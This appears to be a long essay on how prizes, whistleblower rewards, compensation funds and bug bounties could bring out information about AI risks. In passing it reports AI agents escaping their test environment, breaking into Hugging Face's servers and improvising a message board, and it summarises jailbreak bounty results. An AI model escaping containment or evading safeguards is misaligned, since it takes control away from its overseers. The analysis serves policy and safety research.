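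Others soon spoke up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems' goals in line with human intentions, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. An OpenAI safety researcher said AI companies needed to slow down, and a Google DeepMind employee wrote that he worried AI would "kill us all".

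Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) helps explain how one person can have this effect. Suppose 100 employees have the same private worry. One will speak whatever the others do, another will speak once one person has spoken, a third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. If the first employee leaves quietly instead, the others all stay silent, although they have the same worry as before. An outsider who hears nothing cannot tell whether employees are calm or are waiting for someone else to begin.

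Coxon also spoke at a good time. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and The Irish Times reports that employees of several AI companies then met to discuss what to do. In the worked example, a researcher who has seen a warning sign does better to report "unsafe" after an incident raises the audience's estimate of danger from 10% to 40%. This suggests reputation may begin to reward warnings only after something has gone wrong. If alarm continues to grow, researchers with reassuring evidence may stay silent instead.

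Coxon gave up money to speak, leaving two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. That made it harder to accuse him of exaggerating AI's power in order to raise the value of his shares, though it doesn't show whether he was right. His post drew more than 115 million views. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive agreed with him more than he disagreed, and that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, admired his courage but questioned his predictions. Others called his resignation part of a coordinated plot to get regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for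 advice.

His new standing proved fragile. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he still owned shares in OpenAI, and that at Stanford University on 9 November he called them "blood money" but admitted he liked money. People ridiculed him online, and a few days later he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. He now plans to work for a non-profit. The article also says the attention has taken a toll on him, though he says he feels fine.

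Few people who speak out can expect this much attention. Other researchers, especially at Google, had resigned over safety, usually after their shares had vested, but none had alarmed so many people so quickly. Still, a person who loses standing with one audience can gain it with another. Erin Brockovich, one of the cases in Beri and Baker's sample, exposed pollution by the American energy company Pacific Gas and Electric. She received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a well-known campaigner for clean water. She had never worked for the company, so she had no job or friends there to lose. Admiration from campaigners is much less useful to an AI researcher who wants to keep building frontier models.

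### Opinions and new facts

Coxon does not call himself a whistleblower, because he revealed no company secrets. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He argued in the same interview, which Mills (2026) quotes in *Scoop*, that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This claim about competition is plausible, but it is too general for a regulator to investigate, unlike a report of a skipped test or a disabled monitor.

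The public did learn from him and his colleagues how worried some of the people building AI were, which matters to anyone who had assumed that insiders were confident. A survey could partly check this, though the employees who wrote in group chats may have been more worried than those who did not. Sharing an opinion also carries less legal risk than sharing a test result, because it need not reveal trade secrets or other confidential information.

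Reputation should reward a person who reveals a documented fact more reliably than one who shares a worrying opinion, because outsiders may be able to check the fact and give her credit within weeks. But she may have to break a confidentiality agreement to reveal it, and public admiration won't cover her legal fees. If people become famous for sharing worrying opinions but get sued for reporting test results, the public will hear many more opinions than facts.

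People inside AI companies can also reduce the risk by speaking together. Many did so in July 2026 in "Pacing the Frontier", a joint statement about slowing AI development. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* ("AI will kill all humans"), a Greek report, lists among the statement's signatories Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with emerging risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight, and warned that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

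An employee who signs the same statement as her chief executive is unlikely to look disloyal or foolish, and if their fear proves unfounded, the chief executive will have been wrong too. But a statement that many people can sign is likely to be mild. "Pacing the Frontier" called for an option to slow down. It did not accuse any company of acting irresponsibly, whereas Coxon did so two months later, and its signatories did not have to reveal any test results. The statement could make it easier for an employee to say that she wants to slow down, but it could not protect her if she explained which finding had convinced her.

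### Prizes for critics

Honours could give people who report bad news some of the standing that their employers deny them. The Ridenhour Prizes, named after the soldier who exposed the My Lai massacre during the Vietnam War, include an award for truth-telling. The Future of Life Institute gives an award to people who made the world safer with little recognition at the time. In 2017 it honoured Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who objected to launching a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. His family received the $50,000 award 55 years after the crisis and 19 years after his death.

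Prize money cannot compensate an AI engineer for what she may lose by reporting bad news. If 100 critics a year had an equal chance of winning $50,000, the prize would be worth $500 on average to each, while an engineer could easily lose more than $1 million in pay and equity. A prize can do more by changing what others think of the winner. Jurors who have examined her evidence can tell future employers that she was neither careless nor biased, which many employers could not easily find out themselves.

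Prize jurors can reward the wrong people if they wait to see which warnings come true. Someone who calls every new model dangerous will be right sooner or later, and a jury that looks only at that success will overlook the false alarms. Jurors should therefore judge how good the evidence was when the person spoke, even if the disaster never happened. They could also honour researchers who report that a feared danger is absent, because a prize only for alarming claims will encourage people to exaggerate. A prize for documented facts would avoid much of this trouble, since a jury can check the facts within months and honour whoever reported them while that person is still looking for a job.

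Who gives the prize also matters. Coxon's critics cited his support from safety groups as evidence of a plot, and prize money from a campaigning organisation would have strengthened their case. A scientific society whose jury included researchers from AI companies might honour fewer people, but a company would find it harder to dismiss its choices.

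## Would paying whistleblowers bring out more about AI risks?

A prize reaches very few of the people who report bad news, whereas American agencies promise money to anyone whose report leads to a large enough penalty. Some of these whistleblower rewards run to millions of dollars. Nearly all the evidence on them comes from fraud cases, and it suggests that they work. But because each reward is a share of a penalty, whistleblowers would get nothing for reporting the many dangerous things that AI companies can do without breaking a law.

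### How the American programmes pay

The SEC must pay a whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects if her information leads to an enforcement action with penalties above $1 million, including any profits the offender has to hand back. She can submit her tip anonymously through a lawyer. If the case succeeds, the SEC announces it on its website and she has 90 days to apply for a reward. Staff then recommend a percentage and the commissioners decide.

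The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the SEC decides the size of a whistleblower's reward. If the reward is unlikely to exceed $5 million and the whistleblower did nothing wrong, she normally gets the full 30% of the money collected. Otherwise the percentage depends on how important her information was and how much she helped, and the SEC can pay less if she delayed or took part in the offence. A successful applicant may still receive nothing. In September 2025 the SEC approved a reward for someone who had saved its staff a lot of time, but made no payment because it had collected no money from the offender.

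The SEC's total rewards vary greatly from year to year. They fell from $255 million in the 2024 financial year to $60 million in 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026), and recovered to $158 million in 2026. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, still considers the SEC less generous than it was in its years of very large awards.

| Financial year (to September) | Tips | People rewarded | Total rewards |
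|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 25,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | $60 million |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | $158 million |

In 2026 the SEC rewarded one person for every 400 tips it received. A well-informed employee has better odds than that, because many tips are worthless. In 2025, two people sent about 12,000 of the tips. But rewards may soon shrink, since they depend on penalties. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that the SEC's total penalties fell from $17.9 billion in 2025 to $1.1 billion in 2026.

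Under the False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against the federal government, the whistleblower sues the company herself on the government's behalf. The lawsuit is secret at first, while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025) explains that she receives 15–25% of the proceeds if the department takes over, and 25–30% if it declines and she wins. A court can make the company pay three times what the government lost, so her share may be very large.

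Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 False Claims Act suits in the 2025 financial year, up from 980 the year before. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes $5.3 billion of that total to whistleblowers' suits. But six cases made up nearly 60% of the total, and judgments worth more than $2.8 billion were still under appeal, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Whistleblowers also received less than the year before, according to National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026).

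These suits can also take years. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer in 2019, alleging that it exaggerated patients' illnesses to get more money from Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. In 2024 a judge dismissed the case because she thought the Constitution did not let private people bring such suits. An appeals court overturned that decision on 1 September 2026 but sent other constitutional questions back to the lower court, as National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* reports. Seven years after Zafirov sued, no court had decided whether her accusations were true.

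### Paying when prosecutors bring charges

On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department launched a programme that pays whistleblowers $10,000–30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges over health care fraud or fraud on certain federal benefits. Whistleblowers are paid when prosecutors bring the charges. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026) explains that other federal programmes generally pay only after a case is over, which can take years. The Treasury has committed $25 million, enough for more than 800 rewards if all of it went to whistleblowers.

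Early payment matters most to someone who has lost her salary and cannot wait for an appeal to finish. With a fixed range, she also knows roughly what to expect. She can still claim a larger reward later if the case ends in a large penalty, but the Justice Department has full discretion over awards under its corporate crime programme.

The disadvantage is that the government may pay for an accusation that later fails in court, and a defence lawyer can tell the jury that the witness has already been paid. The small size of the reward limits both problems, but it also limits how useful the programme could be for AI. An engineer could buy some legal advice with $30,000, but it would not replace her equity.

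### Do rewards bring out more fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can therefore seek rewards under the False Claims Act, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits.

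The gap is large, but rewards are not the only difference between health care and other industries. Health care staff may also feel a professional duty to patients, for example. The percentages also cover only frauds that came to light, so they don't measure what share of all fraud employees report.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), avoids some of these problems by looking only at suits under the False Claims Act. It compares parts of the country where court decisions had strengthened whistleblowers' financial incentives with parts where they had not. Stronger incentives led to more suits. The government also spent longer investigating the suits and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak cases, those shares should have fallen.

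Rewards might also deter companies from breaking the law. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested this in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), a study of the 2010 law that created the SEC's rewards. Employees of some companies could already earn rewards under state laws, so the federal rewards changed less for them. Berger and Lee used these companies as a comparison group and estimated that the federal rewards made accounting fraud 12–22% less likely at the others. This is an estimate because nobody can count frauds that remain hidden.

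Laboratory experiments give researchers more control, though the stakes are much smaller. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo had volunteers play employees who could report a manager for breaking the law at the public's expense. Some could earn a reward, and some knew that others could express approval or disapproval of what they did. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of such experiments that reached the same conclusion.

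All this evidence concerns people who report law-breaking to an authority that can punish it. It strongly supports rewards where an AI law contains clear duties and large penalties, but we can infer little from it about how rewards would affect the disclosure of legal dangers or researchers' forecasts.

### How large a reward would have to be

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has a $2 million stake in it and believes that she has a 60% chance of losing that stake if she reports a violation. Her expected loss is 0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million. Suppose also that she would receive 30% of any penalty but has only a 20% chance that her report will lead to one. If the penalty is P, her expected reward is

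**0.2 × 0.3 × P = 0.06P**

This equals $1.2 million when P is $20 million, which would give her a reward of $6 million. All of these figures are assumptions, and the required penalty changes a lot with them. If she expected only a 10% share, the penalty would have to be $60 million. If she had to wait five years and valued future money at 10% less for each year of delay, a 30% share would require a penalty of about $34 million. The calculation also leaves out her salary and legal fees, which would raise the required penalty, and her conscience, which would lower it.

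Yehonatan Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) examines how large a reward should be when people can also make false reports. The best reward is larger when the whistleblower stands to lose more, since an offer that does not make up for the loss may bring out nothing. It is also larger when the company gains more from breaking the law, because a more tempting offence takes a higher risk of exposure to deter. Beri and Baker argue that both the loss and the gain are unusually large in AI, where whistleblowers may give up exceptionally well-paid careers and companies could gain a great deal by breaking a rule that slows them down.

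False reports limit how large the reward should be, because a company that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to obey. Suppose, using the figures from the engineer's case, that a company would gain $3 million by breaking a rule and the penalty is $20 million. If only true reports succeed, and they do so 20% of the time, the expected penalty for breaking the rule is $4 million, which is more than the gain, so the company obeys.

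Now suppose another employee is about to leave and would lose only $500,000 by reporting. She invents a violation and has a 10% chance of fooling the agency. Her expected reward is 0.1 × $6 million = $600,000, which is more than she would lose. A company that obeys the rule now faces an expected penalty of 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million. Breaking the rule raises that penalty by only $2 million, to $4 million, and gains the company $3 million, so the company breaks it.

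A larger reward would tempt more people to lie, so better investigation is a safer remedy. If the agency cut a liar's chance of success from 10% to 5%, her expected reward would fall to $300,000 and she would have no reason to make the false report.

The reward must also be smaller than the penalty. If a $20 million penalty carried a $25 million reward, a company could break the law, have an employee report it and share the extra $5 million with her.

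### False tips, delays and moral motives

Staff have to spend time rejecting false tips even when they aren't fooled by them. Beri and Baker cite complaints that the SEC has only 30–50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. If 40 people sorted 26,000 tips, each would handle 650. The workload may grow, as Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblower lawyers say AI is causing a surge of tips.

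The SEC can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for rewards, and it banned five in 2025. An AI agency could do the same, but it would still need staff who can tell a dangerous test result from an ordinary one. Such people are scarce and expensive to hire. Without them, a reward would produce a long queue of tips, and serious warnings might wait months for review.

A percentage reward may also tempt someone to let the harm grow. If an engineer expects a penalty to rise from $20 million to $40 million over the next year, her possible reward doubles from $6 million to $12 million. But waiting is risky because a colleague may report first, and the SEC pays only for original information. Leaving aside the delay itself, she gains from waiting only if she thinks the chance that nobody else will report is above 50%. The SEC also reduces rewards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight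 times in 2025. For a danger that could kill people, a reward that does not grow with the damage would be better.

Most whistleblowers seem to try their employer first, although companies complain that rewards encourage staff to go to the government before managers can fix the problem. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues' 2010 study of people who had sued drug companies, found that 18 of the 22 insiders had first tried to solve the problem inside the company, even though a reward was available outside it.

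Agencies can give whistleblowers more reason to report internally first. The SEC may increase a reward if the whistleblower also used her company's reporting system. If she goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, it treats her information as if she had sent it on the earlier date, so a colleague who contacts the SEC in the meantime does not count as first. The Justice Department's new programme is stricter with compliance staff, auditors and managers, who learn about offences through their work. They generally become eligible for a reward only 120 days after reporting the matter internally.

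AI agencies should be careful about copying the 120-day waiting rule. OpenAI staff first saw agents escaping their test environment in late May 2026, and the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. An employee who reported the escapes in May would not have become eligible for an award until late September. Safety testers discover dangers through their work, so making them wait or excluding them would discourage the people who know most from reporting.

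The remaining worry is that money weakens moral motives, an effect economists call crowding out. A person who would have reported out of conscience may hesitate if colleagues will think she did it for the money. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found some support for this when they asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to illegal behaviour at work under different legal rules (*The Incentives Matrix*, 2010). When people already felt strongly that the behaviour was wrong, a reward could be unnecessary or even reduce reporting.

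Butler, Serra and Spagnolo looked for the same effect in the laboratory and found that rewards did not substantially weaken the influence of social approval. The 2023 review that Beri and Baker cite describes the experimental evidence as conflicting. In Beri and Baker's own cases, the two motives often go together. Money played a part in 27% of them but may have been the only motive in just one, that of Harry Markopolos, who exposed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them, so we can learn little from the cases about how the others would have responded to an offer of money.

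Small rewards are probably more likely than large ones to crowd out moral motives. An engineer who faces an expected loss of $1.2 million may find an offer of $10,000 insulting, whereas $6 million would let her act on her conscience without ruining her finances. She can also refuse the money or give it away. But a large reward gives her employer an obvious way to attack her credibility, so she needs records that others can check.

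### What AI laws could pay

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act pays whistleblower rewards. If lawmakers added them, the amounts would differ greatly because the maximum penalties do. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. For providers of general-purpose AI models, the AI Act allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table assumes a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 30% reward and a 20% chance of success.

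| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $600 million |
| 30% reward | $300,000 | $180 million |
| Expected reward | $60,000 | $36 million |
| Pays rewards now? | no | no |

The expected reward from one maximum penalty under SB 53 would cover a twentieth of the engineer's $1.2 million loss. A single SB 53 violation would not qualify for a reward under the SEC's rules, which require penalties of more than $1 million. To offer larger rewards, California would have to raise its penalties, pay whistleblowers a larger share of them or find the money elsewhere.

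In Europe, a fine of $20 million, a thirtieth of the maximum, would be enough for the engineer. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the first large fine may be under appeal for years. European governments have been much less willing than the American government to pay whistleblowers, and the EU's whistleblower directive protects them instead.

Some AI employees may already qualify for whistleblower rewards under US law. If a developer lied to investors about a model's safety, an employee could report securities fraud to the SEC. If the developer sold the model to a federal agency and lied about its safety, the employee might be able to sue under the False Claims Act, which the Justice Department already uses against contractors that knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements. If an agency paid $50 million for such a model and a court decided that the government had lost the whole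 amount, the company could owe $150 million and the whistleblower could receive $22.5–45 million. But these laws only punish deception, so a company that warned its investors and customers, or promised them nothing about safety, could release the same model without risking a penalty under them.

### When there is no penalty to share

If a company may legally release a dangerous model, no court will impose a penalty. An engineer who warns about the model would then receive nothing from a reward set at 30% of the penalty, but would still face the same expected loss of $1.2 million. Percentage rewards therefore encourage disclosure least where governments have regulated least, and outsiders in those places depend most on insiders to learn about a danger.

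One solution is to turn more dangers into violations. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve the most powerful models before companies train them and again before they release them, as American regulators do with aircraft and drugs. It also calls for better whistleblower protection. A company that secretly used an unapproved model would then be breaking the law, so an employee could report a documented fact and a regulator could fine the company. But an employee who thought an approved model was dangerous would still have no violation to report.

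Governments could instead pay fixed awards for important safety information, whether or not it reveals an offence. To match the engineer's expected loss at the same 20% chance of success, the award would have to be $6 million. Ten awards a year would cost $60 million, perhaps funded by a levy on frontier developers. An award for each hidden test result that showed a serious danger would be fairly easy to administer, because investigators could examine the result, but an award for "serious concerns" would encourage people to exaggerate their fears. Officials would also have to decide how serious a lawful danger was, and both the company and the whistleblower would put pressure on them.

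### Compensation and legal defence funds

A fund could cover whistleblowers' losses instead of rewarding successful reports. If it repaid 80% of any equity the engineer lost, she would risk $400,000 instead of $2 million, and her expected loss would fall from $1.2 million to $240,000. She could then report a danger even if she doubted that officials would act or knew that no law prohibited what she was reporting. The fund would have a 60% chance of paying her $1.6 million, an expected cost of $960,000, so $20 million would cover about 20 such reports.

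Another advantage of compensation over a reward is that a person who still has her job and equity cannot profit from a false report. The fund would have to guard against employees who expect to be dismissed for poor work and report something trivial just beforehand. An independent panel could require evidence that the concern was reasonable and that it contributed to the dismissal, though that contribution is often hard to prove. The panel would also have to value shares that nobody can freely trade. Advance payments would help someone who needs money before the panel decides.

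Legal defence funds are much cheaper. Organisations such as Whistleblower Aid and The Signals Network already help whistleblowers find lawyers or pay for other support. In an hour, an independent lawyer may be able to tell an engineer which official she can safely talk to and which documents she should leave alone. If her employer sues, a fund can keep her from losing simply because she has run out of money. Assuming a full defence costs $500,000, $5 million would pay for ten. But a lawyer cannot recover equity that the law allows the company to cancel, so legal help will seldom be enough for someone with millions of dollars at stake.

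Donors could pay for both kinds of fund, so governments need not. They could also promise support before anyone comes forward, so that an employee knows what to expect when she decides whether to speak up. As with prizes, donors would do best to leave decisions about individual cases to people who do not campaign on AI.

### Private payments for inside information

A wealthy donor could go further and offer money for the information itself. In 2015 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began raising a $100,000 reward for the secret text of a Pacific trade agreement. A donor who feared a particular risk could offer $6 million for proof that a company had hidden it, without waiting for a regulator to act. Such an offer can also cover dangers that break no law.

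Both the employee who sells information and the donor who buys it face serious legal risks. In the United States it is a crime to buy a trade secret knowing it was stolen, and a company can sue a buyer who persuades an employee to break her contract. The 2016 immunity for whistleblowers covers confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, not sales to donors.

Buying stolen information can still expose serious wrongdoing. Germany's foreign intelligence service paid a former employee of LGT, a Liechtenstein bank, more than €4 million for customer data he had copied. The data helped prosecutors convict wealthy tax evaders, including the head of Deutsche Post, the former state postal company. Liechtenstein issued a warrant for the seller's arrest, and he went into hiding. Unlike the German government, a private buyer of AI secrets would have no legal authority to prosecute crimes and might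 not be able to keep the material safe.

An employee hoping for a higher payment may copy far more than she needs to prove her point, including a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without its developer's controls. A rival company or a foreign spy could also pose as a concerned donor. Even honest buyers would encourage people to fake evidence, since buyers cannot check a test result without access to the company's systems.

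Donors could avoid most of these problems by compensating a whistleblower for lost income after she has made a lawful report to a regulator, without receiving the information themselves. This would bring out less information than an open offer to buy secrets, but it would not create a market in dangerous material.

### Rewards for AI rules and international agreements

Beri and Baker propose a dedicated AI whistleblower office that would pay whistleblowers a share of penalties, as the SEC does. They suggest starting from the SEC's 10–30% and paying more if AI penalties are too small for that share to compensate whistleblowers. Auditors might receive less, since they already earn money by looking for violations. Beri and Baker would introduce the programme gradually, because companies might use a very generous one as an argument against mandatory audits. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act,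 the federal bill now before Congress, would not create rewards.

Export controls are the most promising place to begin. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so smuggling them is plainly illegal, and shipping records can often prove it. A 2025 Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give people who report violations a share of the fines. In 2023, the American company Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling disk drives to Huawei, a Chinese company under export restrictions. Even 10% of a penalty that size would be $30 million, far more than the $6 million the engineer needs. Beri and Baker add that the United States could offer foreign informants S visas, which allow people who help American investigators to live in the country.

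Whistleblowers could also help governments check whether other countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, including security features in AI chips, devices that monitor data centres and programmes that encourage staff to report violations in confidence. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner than most of the others because they need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

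The chance that a secret AI project is exposed depends heavily on how many people know about it and how likely each of them is to report it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99%. With 50 people, it is 39%. If the government picks more loyal staff and cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of exposure for a project of 500 people also falls to 39%. The true chance may be lower, because people who work together share fears and beliefs, so their decisions are not really independent.

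A government that breaks an agreement is unlikely to pay a fine that could fund a reward for the whistleblower. Other governments would have to put money into a fund beforehand and decide who may draw on it. They would also have to offer the whistleblower, and probably her family, a safe place to live, because a reward is little use if her own government can arrest her before she collects it.

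## What do bounties for finding flaws reveal, and what do they leave out?

Buying secrets from an AI company's employee is legally dangerous for both the buyer and the employee. A bounty avoids that danger because the company invites people to look for flaws and promises to pay for the ones they report. Bounties reveal many real problems, but only in systems that outsiders can reach, and usually only where the company has chosen to let them look.

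### How a bounty runs

The company first publishes which products people may test, which flaws it will pay for and which methods it forbids. A researcher who finds a flaw sends a report through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, with instructions for reproducing it. The company's staff check the report, rate how serious the flaw is and pay the first person to report it. The rules also set when, if ever, the researcher may publish what she found.

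In October 2026 the security firm Parameter found that an attacker could read a ChatGPT user's private conversations if the user opened a shared link. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October and OpenAI had blocked the attack on ChatGPT's web versions by 26 October. Parameter published its account two days later and said it found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against real users. OpenAI paid $5,000, which the developer Simon Willison thought might be low for a flaw that could expose so much.

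OpenAI raised its rates on 2 November. It now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in its main products and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains how bonuses bring the maximum to $172,000. A flaw in a new feature earns 30% more, a high-quality report adds 15%, and a loyalty bonus for regular participants adds another 15% in OpenAI's example:

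**$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925**

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI has not paid anyone this amount. OpenAI had already raised the limit from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. The November change matters more for ordinary critical flaws. In another of OpenAI's examples, the payment for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. OpenAI also promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days, so Parameter may receive more than its $5,000.

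### Security, safeguards and bias

Security bounties pay for flaws in code and infrastructure, such as the one Parameter found. Safeguard bounties pay for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do things its developer has tried to prevent. Most are for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of questions. Bias bounties pay for evidence that a system treats some groups of people unfairly or does harm in ordinary use.

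In March 2026, OpenAI launched a bounty for safety problems, such as agents that attackers can hijack, that are not conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers through a private programme limited to biological risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also concentrates on biology. The table compares these programmes with those at Google and Microsoft, whose terms date from 2025. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported the $7,500 limit for OpenAI's safety bounty.

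| Programme | What it pays for | Top payment | Who may take part | Rights over the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | the public | finder may publish with OpenAI's permission |
| OpenAI safety | harmful actions by agents; leaks of company information; evasion of account controls | $7,500 | the public | same rules as the security bounty |
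| OpenAI biology | universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | approved applicants | finder signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic safeguards | universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | approved applicants | Anthropic may use and publish the data indefinitely; finder needs consent to publish, even after a fix |
| Google AI products | security flaws and some kinds of abuse | $30,000 with bonuses | the public | finder may publish after giving Google reasonable time for a fix |
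| Microsoft Copilot | security flaws | $30,000 | the public | Microsoft gets a permanent licence; finder may publish after a fix |

Anthropic also runs a separate security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks. Google and Microsoft likewise exclude jailbreaks that only make a model say something harmful.

None of the programmes in the table offers to pay for evidence of bias alone. The best-known bias bounty is still Twitter's from 2021, which offered $7,000 in prizes for finding harm done by the algorithm that cropped users' photos. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won $3,500 for showing that it favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter had already begun phasing out the algorithm, so it had less to lose from the result than a company whose main product was being tested.

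### What two safety bounties found

In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a new safeguard, a set of filters that screen questions and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task over two months. None found a single technique that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the filters blocked too many harmless questions and were expensive to run, so Anthropic could not have used that version in its products.

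In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration of the filters for a week. The company reported that 339 people took part, held more than 300,000 conversations with the model and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one using a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

Together, these results show that an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at random, on average once every 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000/3,700), or 44%. This is only a rough guide because the two bounties tested different versions under different rules. Still, an outsider who took the first result as proof of safety would have been too confident.

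The second bounty was also cheap. Anthropic paid about $15 per hour of work, and 335 of the 339 participants earned nothing. The company has since raised its top payment, first to $25,000 for a bounty in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and later to $35,000.

OpenAI's payments have usually been far below its advertised limits. A few days after the safety bounty opened in March 2026, the Scottish technology site DIGIT found that OpenAI had rewarded two reports through it, paying an average of $500. The older security bounty had rewarded 417 reports, and its payments averaged $591 over the previous three months.

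### Why some dangers never qualify

A company can promise to pay for a flaw only if it can describe in advance what counts as one and check it afterwards. OpenAI once gave this reason for excluding model safety from its bounty. It explained that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research.

OpenAI's safety bounty now accepts some of these problems, but its rules still favour flaws that are easy to check. An attack that hijacks someone else's agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. A method that works 10% of the time would earn no bounty under that rule, even though an attacker who used it on 100,000 people would hijack about 10,000 agents. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would have been an even worse fit, because it had no single bug and testers would have had to agree on how much flattery is too much.

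Companies also need to agree on which jailbreaks are serious. When Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model in July 2026, it said the industry had no consistent way to judge this. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that measures how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it adds it, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the draft scale counts a jailbreak as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. This seems sensible for deciding what to fix first, but a jailbreak may stop counting as severe because other models have become more dangerous.

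The company has a conflict of interest because it decides which systems the bounty covers. It would learn most from attacks on its weakest systems, but it pays less and looks better if it limits the bounty to its strongest. Outsiders also cannot test systems they have no access to. For example, no outside researcher could have seen the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

Bounties generally exclude employees, who know more about a company's internal systems than outsiders do. Microsoft's terms rule out current staff, their close relatives and anyone who worked there in the previous six months. There is a good reason to exclude them, because an engineer who could earn $100,000 for a flaw might put one into the code and have a friend report it. Whistleblower rewards do pay staff, but only if the company has broken the law.

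### What secrecy costs

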